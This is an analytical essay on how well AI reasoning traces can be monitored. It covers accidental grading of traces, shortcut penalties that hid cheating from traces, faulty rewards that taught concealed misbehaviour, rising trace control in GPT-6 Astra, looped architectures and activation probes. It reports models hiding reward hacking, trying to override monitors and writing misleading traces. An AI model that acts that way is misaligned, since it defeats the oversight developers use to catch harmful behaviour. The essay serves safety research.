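OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded reasoning traces while training several released models, affecting under 3.8% of samples in the worst case. It had built an automatic system for detecting trace grading and had run it over its past training. Anthropic has had several such accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the earlier ones, and Webull, an investment platform, carried a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure.

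| Models | Share of training exposed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about whether to avoid it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Technical error, mostly near the end of training |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | About 8% | A second technical error, unnoticed for a long time |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | Anthropic's new controls aim for under 0.1% |
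| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Affected grader found by OpenAI's scan |

Redwood thinks an auditor who knew what to look for would probably have caught the 8% error by reading 100 random grader inputs. If each input independently had an 8% chance of containing a trace, the auditor would have had a 0.02% chance of missing the error (0.92¹⁰⁰). The same audit would have had about a 1% chance of catching the earlier error in Opus 4.6. That error may still have mattered, because it came late in training.

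A developer can also automate a test that changes the trace, leaves the rest of the attempt alone and checks whether the score changes. Redwood guesses that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up. It adds that Anthropic did not rely much on traces to argue that its models were safe, so protecting the traces was not a top priority.

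### What a steady average can hide

OpenAI concluded that its accident had probably done little damage. Graders that could see the trace gave much the same scores as graders that couldn't, and the models' results on the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* stayed fairly constant through the affected training stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

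Redwood Research, which reviewed an early draft of OpenAI's findings, accepts that they rule out a large effect. A small effect on one important kind of statement is harder to exclude. Suppose a model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of its traces, and the grader marks down those attempts and no others. Since the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, the share of all attempts penalised is

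1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. (The review prints 1.5 in 10,000, which is ten times too high.)

Frontier training is so large that even this small fraction could mean many penalties. Redwood suggests the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, in which case 150 million would belong to penalised attempts. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the model would have lost points for such admissions 15,000 times.

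Each penalty can still be large when penalties are rare. Suppose 16 attempts at a task all succeed, but one mentions a power-seeking goal and a penalty cuts its reward from 1 to 0. Under the formula DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, that attempt has an advantage of about −3.87, while the other 15 have about +0.26 each. Any method that compares attempts within a group will treat an outlier in much the same way.

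An average score could easily hide the change. Suppose a monitor judges 90% of 10,000 test runs correctly, and ten of those correct judgements depend on an admission of this kind. If all ten admissions disappear, the monitor's accuracy falls to 89.9%. Chance alone would typically move that figure by about 0.3 percentage points from one set of runs to the next. The tests may also never put the model in a situation where it would have mentioned the goal.

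OpenAI's comparison of graders has a similar limitation. Redwood points out that two graders without access to the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because their prompts differ. The comparison would then miss a further 1% of disagreement caused by the trace.

To judge how much a weak effect matters, Redwood uses a rule of thumb:

equivalent attempts = N × (spread in reward due to the trace / total spread in reward)

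Here N is the number of attempts in training, and spread means standard deviation. If the trace accounted for one ten-thousandth of the spread over 100 million attempts, training would affect the trace about as much as 10,000 attempts graded on the trace alone. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this linear scaling but expects frontier training teams to know much more about it.

OpenAI also ran experiments that put pressure on traces to see whether particular properties changed, such as how confident the traces sounded. The properties tested did not change, even though all but one of the experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, but a habit of occasionally mentioning a bad goal might fade at a very different speed.

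Redwood still mostly agrees with OpenAI. It says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models, and it estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed talk of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even if it did, Redwood expects that the trace would probably still reveal any attempt by the model to do something damaging. The developer would mainly lose early warning that the model had bad goals, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

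A 3% risk is tolerable once, but if ten models each carried that risk independently, the chance that at least one had learned to suppress such statements would be about 26%. Redwood's agreement also depends on trusting OpenAI, which kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had reported selectively.

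### What happened when Google penalised shortcuts

Google's accident had a more visible effect. In October 2026 the company described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the trace as well. The account is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng quotes the main results:

- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the traces.
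- Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who looked only at the traces would have thought that the penalty was working. If the true number of shortcuts rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Telltale words fell much more, which suggests that the model also said less about the shortcuts it did mention, although the two measures may not be directly comparable.

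In a similar run without access to the trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. This doesn't show that the penalty also caused the additional shortcuts, because models often learn to exploit a flawed reward even when nobody penalises their traces, as in OpenAI's frontier coding run. The features Google counted are also only signs of a shortcut, and some may have appeared in honest solutions.

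The trace kept some of its value in Google's run, where nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts were still mentioned at the end. In Baker and colleagues' deliberate experiment, the monitor's recall fell almost to zero. A developer who discovered such an error halfway through training might still have a usable monitor.

Google's result and OpenAI's are easier to reconcile if we separate the share of attempts in which the grader saw the trace from how the trace affected the score. A grader that sees 8% of traces does no harm if its scores don't depend on them, while one that sees far fewer could remove an admission from the traces if it always penalises it. The percentages that companies publish measure only exposure, so Anthropic's 8% isn't necessarily worse than OpenAI's 1.5%.

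### Pressure that arrives through the answer

Even a company with perfect controls on its graders would have to worry about spillover, which Drori and colleagues found in every environment they tested. Spillover acts both through shared weights and through the trace's influence on the answer.

In the earlier example of the airline chatbot that finds a customer tiresome, suppose half of the traces are irritable and half are patient. The reply is courteous 60% of the time after an irritable trace and 90% of the time after a patient one. A grader that sees only replies gives 1 point for courtesy and 0 for rudeness. Irritable traces then earn 0.6 points on average and patient ones 0.9, so training makes patient traces more common even though nobody has graded a trace. If replies were equally courteous after both kinds of trace, grading replies would not change the traces in this way.

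The spillover is therefore strongest where the trace has most influence on the output, which is also where the trace is most useful to a monitor. This doesn't always make monitoring worse. When a developer penalises cheating that it can reliably detect in the output, traces that plan to cheat become rarer because they lead to penalised outputs, and cheating becomes rarer too. Monitoring suffers when plans to cheat disappear from the traces faster than the cheating itself declines. This could happen if the grader judged only whether the output looked honest, because training would then favour the traces that led to the best-disguised cheating.

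A developer could reduce the effect of shared weights by using separate weights for the trace and the answer, as Puerto and colleagues did to improve privacy. It could reduce the effect of the trace's influence on the answer by applying a courtesy score only to the answer's tokens, while still training the trace on the score for solving the problem. Both methods add complications, and neither helps with a model that already has the habit.

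Spillover from training on answers may matter more than the accidental grading of traces. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that Anthropic's models reveal significantly less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do. He thinks training is largely responsible, but guesses that the accidental grading is not the main cause. He argues that Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its trace and its answer, and sometimes does its thinking in the answer. Training pressure on answers would then easily affect the trace. He also suspects that the example traces used to start training may show models reasoning about something without writing it down.

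In its review of OpenAI's accident, Redwood Research also considers it very plausible that spillover and imitation of older models affect monitorability more than the accident did. It warns activists and company staff not to focus too much on preventing trace grading. A commenter on the review adds that imitation could do harm even if the older model's traces were honest, because the new model could learn that a trace should look nice.

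This is a fair criticism of a policy that only keeps graders from seeing traces. But the accidents are far easier to prevent than spillover, so it would be odd to tolerate them because spillover remains.

### When the reward favours the wrong behaviour

An outcome reward can also teach a model to misbehave without giving it any reason to mention the misbehavior in its trace. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested this on three open models of up to 120 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each base model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a faulty reward that contradicted the task. Neither reward depended on the trace.

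A monitor then read the task's stated aim, the prompt and the trace, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing a different aim. The final column below shows the monitorability score averaged over the three models. The score works like the one in *Monitoring Monitorability*, where a coin-flipping monitor gets 0.25.

| Task | What the faulty reward favoured | How often the model did it | Monitorability score |
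|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.21 |
| Rate two responses that people liked equally | Preferring Gemini's response to Claude's | 93–100% | 0.02 |
| Write code that passes every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59–67% | 0.16 |

The monitor flagged only 18% of attempts where a model did what the faulty reward favoured. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote answers up to three times the limit. When rating responses, models rarely discussed in their traces which company's model had written each one. In some coding runs, the traces shrank to phrases such as "Output code", which left the monitor almost nothing to read.

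None of this took much training by frontier standards. The word-limit models trained for 120 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 8 attempts per prompt, or about 15,000 attempts in total. The coding models needed 800 steps, or about 100,000 attempts.

The word "degrades" in the paper's title could mislead. The models seldom misbehaved in these ways before training, so their traces contained few admissions for training to remove. The experiment shows a model learning to misbehave in ways its trace never described, rather than learning to stop describing misbehavior. The result is much the same for a developer who relies on the trace, because the trace doesn't reveal the misbehavior in either case.

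The tasks were also nearly ideal for misbehaviour that doesn't show in the trace. A model can write too many words without planning, and a program that counts words would catch it every time. The biased ratings are more troubling, because a single rating of 0.9 to 0.1 could be an honest opinion. Someone would have to compare many ratings to see that Gemini always won.

Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained the models again, to test whether the problem was the conflict between the prompt and the reward. The average score hardly changed, from 0.21 to 0.19. It fell for two of the models and rose for the third, whose traces listed so many topics to cover that the monitor could predict a long answer.

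Those lists suggest that a trace can produce a behaviour without stating an intention to do so. In another test, Yan and Hewitt gave traces from the trained models to the original base model and had it write the answers. Traces that only listed many topics made it exceed the word limit almost as often as traces that stated an intention to exceed it. A monitor that looks only for stated intentions will miss such cases, but one that predicts a trace's likely effect on the answer may catch them.

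Their remedy is to tell the model what it is really being rewarded for. A language model reads attempts that earned different rewards during a first training run and proposes eight descriptions of the reward. The researchers keep the description that most improves an untrained model's score when they add it to the prompt. They then restart training from the beginning. The model generates half of the attempts with the description in the prompt but is trained to produce them without it, so it gets used to stating the aim unprompted.

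After this training, the monitor caught 85% of the cases on average, up from 18%, and the average score rose from 0.13 to 0.37. One coding trace contained the line "We need to produce buggy solution". The models still misbehaved 79% of the time, down from 87%. The method also caused false alarms for models trained on correct rewards. On the rating task, for example, the description of the correct reward included an instruction to aim for a tie regardless of quality. This was right for these pairs, which people had liked equally, but the monitor flagged it as suspicious.

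A developer with an accurate description of a faulty reward would do better to fix it than to train a model to disclose that it follows that reward. The second training run is worth considering when the fault is too vague or widespread to fix. That run also shows that a trace can become more revealing without anyone scoring it, although the developer chose what the trace should reveal.

Training on faulty rewards can also lead a model to actively conceal reward hacking. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes an experimental version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic trained to pursue reward. When told that someone would check for reward hacking, the model often tried to hide its attempts or override the monitor.

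### Outcome training that makes traces more revealing

Results are more encouraging when the rewards are correct. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* tracked two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, through 800 steps of training on different kinds of data. The rewards depended only on accuracy and format. Most of the tests used hints. The table shows the average change in the monitorability score.

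| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| Following instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All except instructions | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Maths | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement came early. The measure exaggerates this slightly because it judges later gains against the best result from the first 300 steps, which may be partly luck. Still, a developer can't count on long training to keep making traces easier to monitor. Science training made Qwen3-4B's traces less monitorable on programming questions and on tests of whether it was hiding its abilities.

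Training on instruction-following data improved monitorability most consistently. When 600 steps of it followed 600 steps of other training, the best score reached 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and 0.57 for the smaller model, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without such data. Greater capability did not reliably bring better monitorability, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions.

As monitorability improved, the models' responses became less varied and the models paid more attention to the prompt. These changes probably explain the improvement, since the answers did not come to depend more on the trace. A hint is part of the prompt, so a model that attends closely to its prompt is more likely to mention the hint. In Yan and Hewitt's experiment, nothing in the prompt revealed the faulty reward, and the traces mostly discussed what the models had been asked to do. Better results on hint tests may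 therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will disclose a habit it picked up in training.

### Which rewards conflict with honest reasoning

Whether direct pressure spoils a trace seems to depend on what the reward for the output requires. Yan and Hewitt cite 2026 research that tested this by combining a reward for the trace with one for the output. The two rewards conflict if a trace that honestly describes the work needed for a good output would score badly. They are "orthogonal" if an honest trace can score well on both, and "aligned" if writing a high-scoring trace also helps the model produce a good output.

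| Reward for the trace | Reward for the output | Relationship | Expected effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only capital letters | Pass tests that can be cheated | Orthogonal | None, since the model can plan to cheat in capitals |
| Make every step sound | Give the right answer | Aligned | Better |
| Never mention cheating | Pass tests that can be cheated | In conflict | Worse |
| Never mention cheating | Pass tests that can't be cheated | Orthogonal | Little or none |
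| Use very few words | Track a series of coin flips | In conflict | Worse |

The researchers trained models on two tasks: planting a hidden weakness in code, and tracking a series of coin flips to work out the final state. Monitorability collapsed when the rewards conflicted but otherwise stayed high. In the coin-flip task, one length penalty made the model use abbreviations so short that a reader could no longer tell what they stood for. A penalty that left room for clear wording would not have created this conflict, which may help explain why studies of length penalties disagree.

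Conflicting rewards were also harder for the models to learn. Models tend to write out the important steps of a difficult problem, and it took strong pressure to make them do the work while writing something else. This is somewhat reassuring about brief accidents, at least for behaviour the model has to plan in writing, but less so for passing remarks about the model's goals, which it can drop without finding another way to do the task.

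The classification also doesn't cover the failures in Yan and Hewitt's experiment, where no reward applied to the trace, so no conflict could arise. Their models could exceed a word limit or favour Gemini without writing any reasoning about it, whereas the classification starts from traces that already show the important reasoning.

The main difficulty in shaping traces even a little is knowing whether the shaping conflicts with the task reward. A penalty for mentioning cheating is safe only if cheating can't raise the model's reward, and a developer who was sure of that would have little use for the penalty. Developers keep finding flaws in their environments after training has begun, often by reading the traces.

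Nobody has published how much training pressure on reasoning traces is safe for a frontier model. Redwood Research would like OpenAI to repeat its experiments with properties closer to the worrying ones, such as rare mentions of bad goals. A developer could, for example, teach a copy of a model a harmless but distinctive bad habit that it mentions in one trace in a thousand. The developer could then penalise those mentions in different numbers of training attempts, and record when they stop and whether the habit stops too.

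## Whether the benefit is shrinking

A developer that never lets a grader see its models' reasoning traces may still learn less from the traces of each new model. OpenAI tries not to grade traces, but in September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor through its traces than earlier models. If monitorability keeps falling, a developer could still be incurring the monitorability tax after most of the benefit has gone.

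### Two early warnings

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) argues that traces reveal so much because models have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks and struggle to keep things out of a trace even when told to. Researchers now measure how far each reason still holds.

No-trace capability is how much a model can do when it has to answer immediately. AISI expresses it as a time horizon. A four-minute horizon means the model, without writing anything first, correctly answers about half of the competition maths problems that take a person about four minutes. As the horizon grows, a model can plan more misbehaviour silently, which weakens the argument that it must write its plans down.

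Trace control, which OpenAI calls "CoT controllability", is how often a model follows instructions about its own trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome". If a model can't keep one word out of its trace when asked, it probably can't keep a plan out either.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported reassuring results from 13 reasoning models. No current frontier model obeyed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The same models obeyed similar instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time. The models understood the instructions. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes GPT-5.2 noticing that it had used the forbidden word "XOR", writing "Oops", and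 then using it four more times.

Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced models' control over their reasoning traces. In one open model trained on maths, this control fell by more than a factor of ten during training. But OpenAI said it didn't know why control was so low or whether it would stay low, and promised to report the measure for each new frontier model.

Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported very different scores. OpenAI's figures below are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and AISI ran its own version of the test.

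| Model | Trace control (OpenAI) | Trace control (AISI) | No-trace horizon (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 48% | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 93% | 30.9 minutes |

Comparing traces of similar length matters because short ones are easier to control. The Decoder reports a score of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but at 10,000 characters, which is probably more than 2,000 tokens, so comparing it with Astra's 60.9% would exaggerate the change. The rise from 1.7% to 60.9% is a fair comparison, and may even understate the change because Astra fits more reasoning into the same number of tokens.

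One of OpenAI's examples illustrates both warnings. OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. GPT-5.6 Sol named William Clark in its trace anyway. Astra filled its trace with descriptions of sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer.

The no-trace horizon is less certain. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems in training, which would inflate the figure. But the newsletter Understanding AI cites a separate test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a trace were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. On a task where Fable had a 10% chance, Astra would have about a 49% chance. Prior exposure to one set of maths problems is unlikely to explain both results.

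### How much monitoring has suffered

Both measures concern what a model could do, so OpenAI also repeated the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which don't ask the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only traces did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most trace lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. Most of the gap closed when Astra reasoned for longer.

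The gap remained in two of the tests. One checks whether a patient's guess sways the model's diagnosis. Astra's traces gave medical reasons that looked independent of the guess even when it had influenced the diagnosis, but its final answers acknowledged the patient's view more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. In the other, a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary code reorganisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more plainly described it as getting round a restriction.

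A monitor given only the models' actions did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to quirks in the tests. A monitor given everything, including the reasoning traces, generally did worse with Astra. So the improvement in monitoring actions has not made up for the traces becoming less useful to monitors.

Astra also seems to behave better, which would make weaker monitoring less of a problem. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But weaker monitoring also reduces the number of flags. If misbehaviour fell by only a quarter and the share of it that monitors catch fell by a third, flags would still halve (0.75 × 0.67 ≈ 0.5). In *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI relies on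 Astra's traces for important evidence that the model is well aligned, while reporting that those traces have become less revealing.

Later models won't necessarily behave better either. Financial Express, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

### What is causing the decline

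OpenAI studied the causes in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and published the results in November 2026. It found that better pretraining and some architecture changes raise no-trace capability, and that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can raise trace control.

The usual measure of pretraining is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. If p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

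perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ))

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, the perplexity falls to 4. One plausible reason lower perplexity helps a model reason silently is that human writing skips steps. To predict the next line of a proof that leaves out some algebra, a model has to do the algebra without writing it.

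draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that lower perplexity consistently goes with greater no-trace capability, and asks every leading lab to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. This is the most discouraging of the causes. Lower perplexity is one of the main things developers want from pretraining, and no policy about grading traces has any effect on it.

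Astra's control over its traces rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier OpenAI models. This seems to contradict the March result, in which training made traces harder to control. OpenAI is fairly confident that accidental grading of traces was not a significant cause. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests a different cause. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. The open model in the March study was trained only on maths, so it had no such messages to learn from. If this explanation is right, the rise in Astra's control is a form of spillover from supervised messages to traces.

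Mowshowitz doubted in September that greater intelligence alone could explain the decline. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-trace horizon of five to nine minutes, but it was 30.9. He also noticed that monitorability fell most on tasks where a model might have an incentive to hide its reasoning. He suspected, among other things, that pretraining text now includes many discussions of how labs monitor traces. OpenAI's later study partly supports him because it identifies several causes, but it doesn't establish that models hold back for the reason he suspects.

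OpenAI calls its two measures "imperfect proxies" for monitorability. Solving a maths problem silently is different from planning sabotage silently, and being able to alternate capital and small letters does not mean a model can conceal a motive. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of whether models can evade a monitor, but Inc. Russia reports that models with more trace control were not always more successful. The measures are best used as warnings that monitoring should be tested directly. Even so, OpenAI concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more intelligent.

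### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Astra uses recurrent depth. An ordinary transformer passes information through its layers once for each token it writes. With recurrent depth, the output of a later layer goes back to an earlier one, and the model runs those layers again before it writes anything. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times, in the order 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight steps of processing instead of four. Each extra step lets the model get further with a problem before it has to put an intermediate result into words. Until then, the result exists only as a long list of numbers that researchers can't reliably read.

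News of the technique set off a public argument in September. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve monitorability. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. In an open letter quoted by Understanding AI, the researchers argued that frontier companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

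Pachocki had already answered similar criticism by writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten explains that depth matters because monitoring depends on how many steps a model can take between one written token and the next, and a company can add steps by looping layers or by building more of them. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96, and hardly anyone complained that GPT-3 was harder to monitor.

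This is a good answer to the claim that Astra has stopped reasoning in words. It doesn't show that the looping was harmless, since OpenAI's study found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning. It also doesn't settle what later models will do, because a developer that has made two passes work may try four, and then ten. Limited computing power would slow this down, since every extra pass uses some that could have gone into writing more tokens. Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody can yet train a model to loop until it has solved a whole problem, partly because models learn how to reason from human text.

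The two sides agree more than they appear to. While still at OpenAI, Korbak attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence, not to its architecture. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on trace monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He thinks no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

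They differ over what a company should do in the meantime. Taken literally, the researchers' rule would forbid better pretraining, since lower perplexity also reduces monitorability, and forbidding it would stop most progress in AI. The researchers may well intend this for as long as companies depend on traces. A narrower rule would forbid only changes that harm monitoring a lot for a small gain, and looping might be one of them. When Astral Codex Ten's author asked Claude Fable about doubling a model's layers, it estimated that looped layers would give about an eighth of the benefit of real ones. That is only a model's guess, and looping also saves memory, but the estimate suggests that a company could give up some looping without losing much capability.

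OpenAI's own rule is looser. It says in Astra's system card that it will not accept further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it doesn't say what the limit is. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was again harder to monitor through its traces in some tests. Outsiders can't tell how close the company came to its limit, or whether the limit would ever stop a release.

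### Monitors that don't need a trace

Both the researchers' rule and OpenAI's would let a company rely less on traces once it has something to replace them. The obvious replacement is monitoring actions, and OpenAI thinks the most destructive actions would usually be recognizable as harmful on their own. But monitoring actions works badly for finding out why a model did something. If a model does poorly on a safety test, its actions alone rarely show whether it failed on purpose.

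Other monitors read activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. One simple kind, a probe, is a small program trained on example activations to recognise a property such as whether the model is about to give an unsafe response. It can work even when the model writes nothing, and the model can't evade it just by choosing different words.

Tools that examine a model's internals are not ready to replace reasoning traces. Understanding AI notes that research on model internals has produced valuable insights but few practical ways to supervise what models do. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring among other alternatives, but admits it is quite uncertain whether these efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring. According to Mowshowitz, researchers from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, will work inside OpenAI to help it monitor and debug training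 runs.

Pachocki sees promise in combining the two approaches by training monitors that directly access a network's internals and building on ideas from trace monitoring. Some evidence suggests that the approaches can help each other. When Bakker and Anwar trained ordinary models to write more informative traces, both probes and trace monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

Monitoring activations instead of traces wouldn't remove the problem of training pressure. If a developer penalised a model whenever a probe flagged it, the model could learn to represent the same plan in a way the probe misses, much as OpenAI's penalty on bad thoughts taught a model to leave its cheating out of the trace. Nobody could read the activations to check whether this had happened. To test a probe, researchers also need independent evidence of what a model was thinking, and traces are currently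 one of the few sources.

### Protecting what remains or ceasing to pay

Declining monitorability can be a reason to give up on untrained traces. Take the earlier example in which each missed case costs $100, and shaping the trace halves misbehaviour from 10% of runs to 5% but leaves the monitor with only the 60% recall it gets from actions. The most it is worth paying to leave traces untrained then depends on how well the monitor does with them:

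| Recall with untrained traces | Most it is worth paying, per run |
|---|---|
| 95% | $1.50 |
| 90% | $1.00 |
| 85% | $0.50 |
| 80% | Nothing |

If leaving traces untrained costs 75 cents a run, it is well worth the money when the monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour. If recall fell to 85%, it would no longer be worth it, even though the monitor would still catch most misbehaviour.

The drawbacks of keeping traces useful may grow at the same time. Leaving traces ungraded doesn't counter the effects of better pretraining or changes in architecture, so a developer may also have to accept longer reasoning or forgo looped layers. Shorter traces do reduce one drawback, wasted tokens, but they are also the main reason Astra is harder to monitor.

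The remaining benefit is more worth protecting for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard problem inside unrelated text. Even if the 30.9-minute horizon is accurate, an agent that works for days will meet many problems beyond it. The traces are therefore losing their value first for catching small, simple misbehaviour, much of which does little harm. A developer could train traces for routine questions and leave them untrained for long agentic work. It would need separate models or weights, because habits learned on routine questions might otherwise carry over.

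It is uncertain how long even this benefit will last. Mowshowitz thinks that if capability gains alone explain Astra's results, trace monitoring is unlikely to survive another year without active efforts to improve it. He also fears a race to the bottom, in which companies stop protecting traces because they believe a rival already has. A rule that bound every company would remove that excuse, and because all of them would share the burden, none would lose ground by protecting traces.

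A developer also has a reason to leave its traces untrained for a while even after the benefit seems to have become smaller than the drawbacks. It can start training them at any time, but it may not be able to undo the effects, because new models learn partly from the outputs of older ones. Bakker and Anwar recovered only part of what their damaged models had lost, and nobody has published a similar repair of a frontier model. If monitors of internal activity become reliable in two years, a company that waited until then will have left its traces untrained for longer than was worthwhile. But if it starts training them early and those monitors turn out not to work, it might have no good way to find out what its models are planning.
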